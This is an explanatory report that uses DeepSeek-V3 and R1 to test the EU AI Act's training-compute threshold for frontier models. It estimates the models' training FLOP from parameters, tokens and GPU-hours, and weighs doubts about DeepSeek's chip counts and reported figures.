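# DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a test case for defining frontier AI by training compute

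## What did DeepSeek release, and what is a compute-based definition of frontier AI?

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The European Union and some American states place extra duties on developers of the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models, and identify these models partly by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train them. By DeepSeek's own figures, V3 and R1 took roughly a third of the EU's threshold, yet the company reported results close to those of the best Western models. If both claims are true, a frontier model fell below the EU's threshold.

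### The two models

DeepSeek is a research lab in Hangzhou that grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that three computer scientists founded in 2016, according to IBM's explainer *DeepSeek*. Its V3 is a general-purpose chat model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That cost excludes earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek rated V3 as comparable to the leading closed models of the time (models whose developers keep the inner workings private), including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

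R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before answering. DeepSeek (2025) described its performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1", the reasoning model OpenAI was selling at the time, and released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it.

Within days R1 was mainstream financial news, partly because of its price. VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* reported that OpenAI charged $15 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer fed into o1 and $60 for every million that came out, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19, about one twenty-seventh as much. A low selling price is weak evidence about training, since it depends on the cost of running the model and the seller's margin. But DeepSeek also claimed to have trained its models for a fraction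 of what its rivals spent, and without access to the same computing power. These claims gave people reason to doubt that only the biggest spenders could reach the frontier, an assumption that had already been written into law.

### What training compute measures

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, usually the longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to follow instructions.

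A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or addition. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The similar abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second, which measures speed rather than total work.

For a model that uses all its parameters on every token (a "dense" model), the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a standard approximation:

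C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's examples is a small model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 130 times higher. A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips reached. The Commission's examples assume that an Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in practice. At that rate, a single chip would need about 640 years to perform 10^25 operations, and a cluster of 2,000 chips would need about four months.

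V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and a routing mechanism picks a few of these blocks for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion, its active parameters, are used to process any one token. P in the formula has to be the active count, because the other parameters do no arithmetic for that token. A dense model of V3's full size, which would use all its parameters for every token, would need about eighteen times as much compute to train on the same text.

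R1 was also trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. The researchers started from V3's base model and first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and fixed rules scored them by checking whether a mathematical answer matched the known solution or a computer program passed a set of tests. The training software favoured answers that scored above their group's average. During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the team added a few thousand example answers in a conversational style, a further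 stage of fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning.

### Why regulators chose compute

A regulator who wants to monitor the most capable models would ideally measure capability directly. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, acknowledges one obstacle, which is that a model's full range of capabilities may be better understood only after it is on the market. The Act uses training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability.

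Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, give four reasons for using training compute. The most basic is that compute tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which models trained with more compute predict text with lower error. The study reproduces data from the research group Epoch AI on 231 language models, which show this trend clearly. The relationship is weaker for useful work than for predicting text. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with average performance over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single one. They add that methods applied after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning, can greatly improve particular skills with modest extra compute. DeepSeek used such methods to produce R1.

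Training compute can also be estimated before there is a model to test. Developers have to reserve chips well before a large training run, so they know roughly how much computation it will take. The European Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they have at most two weeks to notify the Commission.

In principle, outsiders can check the figure by calculating compute once from the chips and once from the parameters and tokens, then comparing the results. Cloud companies that rent out chips also hold usage records that could confirm a total without exposing the model's design, though Erben and colleagues warn that regulators may need new legal powers to obtain them. These checks help little with DeepSeek, which trained V3 on its own cluster, so outsiders depend largely on what the company chose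 to publish.

The remaining reason for using a compute threshold is that large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies and university groups. In its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission estimated that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros and expected the rule to concern "a handful of companies". DeepSeek's $5.576 million training cost for V3 is far below that range.

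The Commission has only ever presented training compute as a stand-in for a model's generality and capabilities. It uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, and in explaining that choice it called training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It kept the measure because it had found nothing more suitable, but left open the possibility that this could change.

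### The European rule

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides general-purpose AI models into two tiers. Every provider (the Act's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models "with systemic risk". A model enters that tier mainly by having "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines as capabilities at least equal to those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

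Under the current text of Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, as given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. American rules have usually set the threshold at 10^26, ten times higher.

The legal test is capability, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets it. The provider of such a model may argue that it falls short of the most advanced models, but must supply the evidence. A model below the threshold may still have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can decide to designate it as posing systemic risk.

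The definition is in tension with the compute threshold. A model has to do more to meet the definition as the best models improve, and the European Commission has confirmed that it has no fixed level of capability in mind, but the threshold stays the same until someone changes it. Better training methods also let developers get more out of the same compute, so the models just below the threshold grow more capable from year to year. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible causes. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026 to address delays in implementing it, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

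For a provider in the upper tier, the additional duties, as listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, are to:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, without undue delay;
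- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Classification also matters to a company like DeepSeek because providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the ordinary documentation duties, but only if the model does not pose systemic risk. The duties for both tiers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025, as V3 and R1 were, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

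### Two ways for a threshold to fail

A compute threshold can cover models that are not especially capable and miss others that are. Erben and colleagues argued that the EU's threshold already covered earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk, and recommended raising it to 10^26. DeepSeek may be an example of the opposite problem. In a spring 2025 statement published in Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute".

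Raising the threshold would catch fewer weak models but miss more strong ones, so reducing one error increases the other. A company can contest the classification if its weak model is above the threshold, but the extra duties do not apply to a strong model below it unless the Commission notices and acts.

Whether DeepSeek is a case of the second error depends on three separate facts. The first is how much compute was used to train V3. If it was more than about three times what DeepSeek's figures imply, V3 would have been above the threshold, and the episode would show a problem with disclosure rather than with thresholds.

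The Act judges a model's capability against the most advanced models, but DeepSeek claimed parity only with particular rivals on particular tests. DeepSeek itself reported that V3 trailed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on factual questions in English. A model can be excellent at competition mathematics and still fall short of the frontier overall.

The legal total can exclude some of the compute a company uses to develop a model. Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, it includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The European Commission lets providers leave out exploratory experiments that contributed only lessons to the final model. In distillation, where a model is trained on the outputs of a "parent" model, they may also leave out the compute used to train the parent. A model can therefore fall below the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if developing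 it took more compute than that.

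## How much compute did DeepSeek-V3 and R1 take to train?

DeepSeek published enough about V3 to calculate its training compute either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used and how long they ran. Both methods give a total of about a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, or slightly more, depending on which operations one counts. Turning V3's base model into R1 added a few per cent at most.

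### Counting from parameters and tokens

V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard approximation therefore gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 6 is the number of operations per active parameter per token. When the model reads a token and predicts the next one (the forward pass), the chip multiplies each active parameter by one number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The training software then works backwards from the error in the prediction (the backward pass). It calculates how the error depends on the signals passing between the layers and on the parameters themselves. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so together they add four operations. Epoch AI used the same split in its January 2025 analysis of R1's training, and the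 *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the three corresponding matrix multiplications.

The active count follows from the model's design. V3 has 61 layers, and 58 of them contain experts. Each of those 58 has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 "routed" experts, of which the routing mechanism picks eight per token. An expert consists of three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 parameters. Epoch AI multiplied out these numbers from the model's public configuration file and found that the routed experts hold about 654 billion of the 671 billion parameters. Each token uses one in 32 of the routed experts, or about 20 billion of their parameters. The other 17 billion or so parameters work on practically every token, so the active count is about 37 billion. An expert that the router skips contributes nothing to the prediction, so it needs no arithmetic in the backward pass either.

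Outsiders can check the active parameter count by downloading the model, but they have only DeepSeek's figure for the number of training tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, three times what it reported.

Idle experts still take up space in the chips' memory, and the chips have to send each token to wherever its experts are, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains. But the saving in arithmetic is large. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, puts V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token. It puts Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with fewer total parameters, at 2,448 billion, nearly ten times as many.

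The engineers' figure of 250 billion operations per token is slightly higher than the 222 billion that the approximation gives (6 × 37 billion). Attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the ones before it, probably accounts for the difference. Some of its operations involve no parameters, so a formula based on parameters leaves them out. The number of these operations per token grows with the length of the text. For texts of 4,096 tokens, the length that Zhao and colleagues assumed and the maximum that DeepSeek used in pre-training, V3's published dimensions imply about 30 billion extra operations per token, which almost exactly closes the gap. With these operations included, pre-training took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

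Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, calculated 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP from the number and width of V3's layers, and found the agreement with DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours "remarkably good". Some of that agreement is luck, because two of Press's choices partly offset each other. Press counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation instead of the usual two, which halves the total. Press also assumed that DeepSeek did most of the training on texts of 32,000 tokens, about eight times the real length, which raises the total. With the usual convention and the shorter texts, the same formula gives about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, in line with the engineers' count.

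### Counting from chips and hours

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for V3's pre-training. A single chip would need 9.6 billion seconds to do that work. The compute is then

9.6 × 10^9 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieved.

A chip's peak speed depends partly on how precisely it stores numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic in FP8, a format that uses eight bits per number instead of the more common 16, and a chip can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. Peak speed also depends on the version of the chip. The H800 is a variant of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, and both come in a PCIe version, which plugs into a standard server slot, and a faster SXM version, which needs a purpose-built board.

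Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists peak 8-bit speeds of 3,026 trillion operations per second for the PCIe version and 3,958 trillion for the SXM version. These figures assume that half of the parameters are zero, so the chip can skip half of the multiplications. Ordinary training doesn't allow this, and the peaks without it are half as high, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a page of technical specifications. They are about 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second for PCIe and 2.0 × 10^15 for SXM. The H800 has the same peaks. According to Zhao and colleagues, the changes Nvidia made to comply with regulations slowed the links between chips and calculations in a high-precision number format, neither of which affects the 8-bit peak.

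Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek had the PCIe version and arrived at a utilisation of about 23%:

9.6 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^15 × 0.23 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This matches the result from parameters and tokens, but the match is not evidence in itself, because Epoch AI worked backwards from that result to get the 23% utilisation. Still, 23% appears believable for such a run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training when estimating compute for two other Chinese developers. They chose this fairly low range because the H800 has slower connections than the H100.

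Zhao and colleagues later wrote that DeepSeek uses the SXM version, so the assumption about the form factor was wrong. At that version's higher peak throughput, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP implies a utilisation of only 17%, which is still within the range.

Zhao and colleagues also reported that the cluster's 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day when training V3. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the number DeepSeek had published five months earlier. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens per step for most of the run, and Zhao and colleagues give 19.9 seconds per step, which also works out to 272.8 billion tokens a day. All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows that the account is consistent but doesn't independently confirm it.

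At 250 billion operations per token, this pace means that each chip performed about 385 trillion operations per second, which matches the speed Zhao and colleagues state. They report this as 39% utilisation, rather than the 17% above, mostly because they divided by the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion, although most of the arithmetic ran in 8-bit. Measured against the 8-bit peak, 385 trillion is 19%. The remaining difference of two percentage points comes from the attention operations, which the simple formula leaves out. Combining the 39% with the 8-bit peak would give 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, double the correct figure.

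The engineers also give a higher speed for the same run, 432 trillion operations per second. This figure includes the half of the attention calculation that compares tokens with later ones, which the model can't use because it has to predict each token from the text before it. Over all of pre-training, the lower speed of 385 trillion operations per second gives a total of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the higher speed gives 4.1 × 10^24.

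### What it would have taken to reach 10^25

The same sum shows how hard the chips would have had to work to pass the EU's threshold within the reported hours.

| H800 version | Peak 8-bit speed (operations per second) | Utilisation implied by 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Utilisation needed for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe (assumed by Epoch AI) | 1.5 × 10^15 | 23% | 69% |
| SXM (reported by DeepSeek) | 2.0 × 10^15 | 17% | 53% |

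Even 53% is well above what one would expect. At 35%, the top of the range Denain and Wu used, the SXM chips would have performed 6.6 × 10^24 operations, two-thirds of the threshold.

The 8-bit peak also overstates the maximum compute for the run, because DeepSeek kept some parts of the calculation, including attention and the routing of tokens, in 16-bit or higher precision, where the chip is slower. If DeepSeek had done the whole run in 16-bit, 2.664 million GPU-hours would have yielded 9.5 × 10^24 operations even at 100% utilisation, which is below the threshold.

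Communication between the chips lowers the realistic limit further. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips, so most tokens had to travel to other chips and back at every layer. Epoch AI estimated that if all this data had gone over the slower network between servers, delivering the tokens to their experts in the forward pass would have taken 11 days of a 55-day run. Collecting the results and repeating the exchange in the backward pass could have pushed the total past 55 days. DeepSeek avoided this by sending each token to at most four servers and transferring data while the chips were calculating, which required 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication. Epoch AI concluded that the real puzzle was why the run had been so expensive, given how little arithmetic it involved.

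To pass 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would therefore have needed far more GPU-hours than it reported, about 8 million at the stated rate of 180,000 per trillion tokens.

### V3's hours and dollars

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the training into three stages:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
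| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Denain and Wu used rental prices from $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, which would put the cost of training V3 between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. The compute is the same at either price, so GPU-hours are more useful than dollars for a threshold in FLOP.

In the context extension stage, DeepSeek trained V3 to handle longer texts, first up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000. The batch sizes in the report imply that this stage covered about 126 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the pre-training data, yet the stage took 4.5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training, probably because attention takes much more compute on longer texts. Estimating the stage's compute from the number of tokens, including attention, gives about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, while estimating it from GPU-hours gives 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming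 the chips ran as fast as they did in pre-training.

Post-training, in which V3 learned to follow instructions, took less than 0.2% of the GPU hours. V3's three training stages total about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP with the simple formula for pre-training, or between 3.8 and 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP with attention included throughout.

### What R1 added

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not say how much compute the reinforcement learning had taken, so Epoch AI estimated it. From charts in DeepSeek's paper, Epoch AI read about 8,000 training steps and an average answer length of about 4,000 tokens. The paper did not give the batch size, so Epoch AI used the 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question from DeepSeek's earlier work. Multiplying these four numbers gives about 2 trillion tokens generated during training.

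Each of these tokens takes more compute than a token in pre-training. When V3 generates text at a length of 4,000 tokens, attention takes about as much arithmetic as the parameters do, so generating a token takes four operations per active parameter instead of two. Learning from it takes the usual four, for a total of eight. Multiplying 2 trillion tokens by 37 billion active parameters and eight operations gave 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the experimental R1-Zero. That would cost about $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as in pre-training.

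Epoch AI called the batch size the biggest source of uncertainty in its estimate. The final R1 went through a further round of reinforcement learning, which might have doubled the cost, but the assumed batch size might also have been too high, so Epoch AI kept its estimate of $1 million for everything after V3. Its later article *How far can reasoning models scale* repeated the estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP and put it at about 20% of V3's pre-training compute.

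In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper with the missing numbers. It was the first time DeepSeek had put a figure on R1's training cost, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The current text of *DeepSeek-R1* lists them, again at $2 per hour:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
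| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The runs used 512 chips, a quarter of the number that trained V3, for about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1.

Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers, far fewer than the 65,536 Epoch AI had assumed. Over 10,400 steps, that makes about 5.3 million answers, roughly a hundredth of the number in the estimate. With this correction and the same average answer length, Epoch AI's formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The true figure may be a few times higher, since answers grew longer during training, noticeably so after step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

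The GPU-hours also rule out the original estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 operations. In 101,000 hours, H800s running at their full 16-bit speed could perform only 3.6 × 10^23. In 8-bit, they would have needed 85% utilisation to reach the estimate, and reinforcement learning usually runs far below that. A model generates its answers one token at a time, so the chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu put utilisation for this kind of training at 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix.

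These percentages of the 16-bit peak, over all 147,000 hours, give between 5 × 10^21 FLOP (at 1%) and 1 × 10^23 (at 20%). If the chips worked mainly in 8-bit, the upper end doubles to 2 × 10^23. A reasonable middle value is 5 × 10^22, about 1.5% of V3's compute. The fine-tuning between the rounds of reinforcement learning takes comparatively little compute. DeepSeek's main dataset for it had about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, and two or three passes through them take 2 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

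Epoch AI's dollar estimate was about three times too high, while its FLOP estimate was at least ten times too high. The dollar estimate was closer because Epoch greatly overestimated both the number of answers and how efficiently the chips would process them, and these errors partly cancelled out.

The $294,000 covers only the steps from V3's base model to R1. DeepSeek had already paid for the base model, which supplied R1's architecture, its 671 billion initial parameters and most of what it knew about language and the world. The headline that R1 cost $294,000 to train is therefore misleading about what it takes to build such a model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the sum came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. At DeepSeek's own prices, the two together come to about $5.9 million and 2.9 million GPU-hours. The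 EU measures compute cumulatively, so R1's legal total also includes the pre-training of V3.

### Totals and margins

The table below takes DeepSeek's reported tokens and GPU-hours as given. For V3, the low end of each range comes from the simple formula, and the high end includes the full attention calculation. For R1's additional training, the range reflects the unknown utilisation and number format. The ranges do not account for false reporting or the experiments DeepSeek left out of its figures. Those experiments would have to add nearly twice as much compute as the official training to bring V3 up to 10^25 FLOP. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 30 times V3's total.

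| Training | Best estimate (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) | 10^25 is higher by a factor of | 10^26 is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training only | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3–4.1 × 10^24 | 3.0 (2.4–3.0) | 30 (24–30) |
| V3, all stages | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.3–4.3 × 10^24 | 2.9 (2.3–3.0) | 29 (23–30) |
| R1, additional training only | 5 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^21 – 2 × 10^23 | 200 (50–2,000) | 2,000 (500–20,000) |
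| R1, including V3 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.3–4.5 × 10^24 | 2.9 (2.2–3.0) | 29 (22–30) |

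## Can DeepSeek's reported figures be believed?

All of these totals depend on numbers DeepSeek published about itself, which many people doubted in early 2025. Most of the doubts were about how many chips DeepSeek owned or how much money it had spent, neither of which shows how much compute went into V3. Outsiders have fairly good evidence about the type of chip but cannot check the number of training tokens. For V3 to have passed 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to understate that number about threefold, and no one has published evidence that it did.

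### The 50,000 chips

The most widely repeated accusation came from Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplied training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta. Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (2025) reported that Wang told CNBC on 23 January 2025 that China had far more H100 chips than people thought. Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* reported that Wang's understanding was that DeepSeek had "about fifty thousand H100s" and could not talk about them because of American export controls.

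The technology newsletter Stratechery guessed that Wang got this number from a November 2024 tweet in which Dylan Patel of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis said DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" GPUs. Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100 and two versions made for China, the H800 and the H20. If the guess is right, Wang mistook a count of the whole generation for a count of H100s.

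On 31 January, SemiAnalysis published a fuller estimate in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). It put DeepSeek's access at around 50,000 Hopper chips, but noted that this is not the same as 50,000 H100s. About 10,000 were H800s, another 10,000 were H100s, and the rest were H20s. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put the number of H20s at about 30,000 in his testimony to the US Congress, *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive* (2025). DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the two companies kept them in several places and used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training. *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that running them cost another $944 million.

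These are outside estimates, and Allen noted that SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources. Others gave lower or vaguer numbers. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* cited estimates equivalent to 20,000 to 50,000 A100s, an older and slower Nvidia chip. DeepSeek's cofounder Liang Wenfeng has acknowledged owning 10,000 A100s, according to Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs*.

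### Four quantities that the dispute confused

Patel and colleagues objected to treating the cost of one training run as the cost of developing the model. They called the widely quoted training cost of $6 million "wrong" and compared it to taking one item on a bill of materials for the price of the whole product. They did not dispute the GPU-hours, and DeepSeek had itself written that its figure of $5.576 million left out earlier research and experiments. Press reports such as TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* then compared that figure with Patel and colleagues' $1.6 billion, although the two sums measure different things.

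Four quantities were in play, and only the last of them bears on a compute threshold:

| Quantity | Figure | What can change it without changing V3's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips DeepSeek had access to | about 50,000 (Patel and colleagues) | buying chips for trading, research or customers |
| Money spent on hardware | $1.6 billion for servers, $944 million to run them (Patel and colleagues) | the same purchases, or a change in chip prices |
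| Rental cost of V3's training | $5.576 million (DeepSeek) | a different price per GPU-hour |
| FLOP in V3's training | 3.3–4.3 × 10^24 (from DeepSeek's figures) | nothing |

Even specialists have misstated what the $5.576 million covered. DeepSeek's table includes 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training, but Allen told Congress that the figure left out that stage.

A company can own a large fleet of chips and use only a small part of it for a training run. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported for V3 are about 4% of 50,000. Meta's ratio was similar. It announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s, according to Erben and colleagues, and trained its largest Llama 3 model on just over 16,000 chips, or about 5%. Interconnects suggested that the 2,048 chips were probably DeepSeek's most effective cluster for pre-training, and that its other chips were elsewhere or lacked the fast connections that a large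 run needs. A company also needs chips for experiments during the main run and for answering users' questions afterwards.

Interconnects estimates that operating DeepSeek for a year costs closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million, counting hardware, electricity and a technical team large enough to supply 139 authors for the V3 paper. The reported $5.576 million could still be true, because it covers only the chip time for training one model.

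The fleet does show what DeepSeek could have done. At the speed its engineers reported for V3, 20,000 H800s and H100s working together would finish V3's training in about six days and pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 15. If SemiAnalysis was right, DeepSeek had enough hardware to train a model above that threshold, but whether V3 was such a model depends on how much compute its training run used.

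### Did DeepSeek have a reason to lie?

The suspicion rested mainly on export controls. The United States has never allowed sales of the H100 to China, and it allowed sales of the H800 only until October 2023, when it decided that chip was also too powerful. Allen argued that DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any training on H100s, because admitting it would mean confessing to something illegal under American law. DeepSeek could also have obtained the chips, since industry sources told Allen that smugglers were bringing H100s into China on a large scale by early 2024. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on them.

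Saleem reported in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With US Export Restrictions* that Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export rules. Nvidia sold the chips, so it had an interest in the answer. The way DeepSeek built V3 is better evidence. Its engineers used a low-level language, close to the chip's own instructions, to write the software that manages communication between chips. Stratechery argued that so much effort makes sense only on H800s, which have slower links to other chips than H100s do. Allen accepted this as strong evidence that DeepSeek used many H800s, but not as proof that it used nothing else.

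The type of chip hardly matters for the EU's threshold, however, because the H800 and the H100 have the same peak speed in the formats that V3 used. DeepSeek's FLOP total could therefore be right even if the company lied about using H100s. The H100's faster links might have raised utilisation, but passing 10^25 FLOP in the reported hours would have required roughly three times the utilisation that the reported token count implies.

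The desire for publicity bears more directly on the total. Interconnects observed that a Chinese company short of chips gains from appearing to do more with less, and that readers should keep this in mind when reading its compute figures. A company with that aim might well understate its training tokens or GPU-hours.

### What a lie would have to look like

Anyone can count V3's parameters, so if the compute total is false, the token count must be false. The true count would need to be about 45 trillion tokens instead of the reported 14.8 trillion, or about 40 trillion if the total includes attention compute.

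If DeepSeek had lied only about the number of tokens, the lie would be fairly easy to detect, because the chips would have had to run at an implausible 53% of their 8-bit peak to process all the tokens in the reported hours.

A lie about both the token count and the GPU-hours would be much harder to catch. If DeepSeek divided the true figures by the same number, the ratio between them would stay the same, and every consistency check would still pass. At the reported pace, DeepSeek would have had to hide about 5.4 million GPU-hours along with the tokens. The run would have taken 165 days instead of 54 on 2,048 chips, or the same 54 days on about 6,200 chips. Both are physically possible. DeepSeek released V3's predecessor, V2, in May 2024 and V3 that December, which leaves room for a 165-day run, and 6,200 chips is fewer than the 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate.

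The agreement between DeepSeek's numbers supports its account of how fast the chips ran more than its account of how long they ran. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could not confirm that DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s, but calculated that the published methods would achieve the reported efficiency on those chips. A full test would require buying H800s and repeating the work, which the paper considered slow and expensive.

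There are still reasons to think the token count is roughly right. Epoch AI judged 14.8 trillion tokens to be in line with other models of V3's scale, whereas 45 trillion would have been three times as many. A 165-day run would also have been a strange choice. Interconnects described training a single model for several months as extremely risky, because it ties up a company's most valuable chips while methods improve elsewhere. And a deception would have had to involve much of a very large team, some of whom published more details of the same run five months later.

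Epoch AI thinks the run used, if anything, a lot of GPU hours for its size, which also makes DeepSeek's figures more credible. If the company had understated its hours to look efficient, its chips would probably appear to have worked too fast. This is evidence against DeepSeek having understated the hours alone, but it doesn't rule out that it understated both the hours and the number of training tokens.

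Stratechery calculated the training compute using 333 billion operations per token instead of the 250 billion that DeepSeek's engineers gave. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, this comes to 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still only about half the threshold. Stratechery concluded that the burden of proof lay with those who doubted DeepSeek's figures.

Many of those doubters were suspicious because V3 seemed to perform too well for its reported compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute and did clearly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the difference to better training methods and found no evidence of under-reporting. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic and wanted stricter export controls, also accepted that DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost, at least in some respects.

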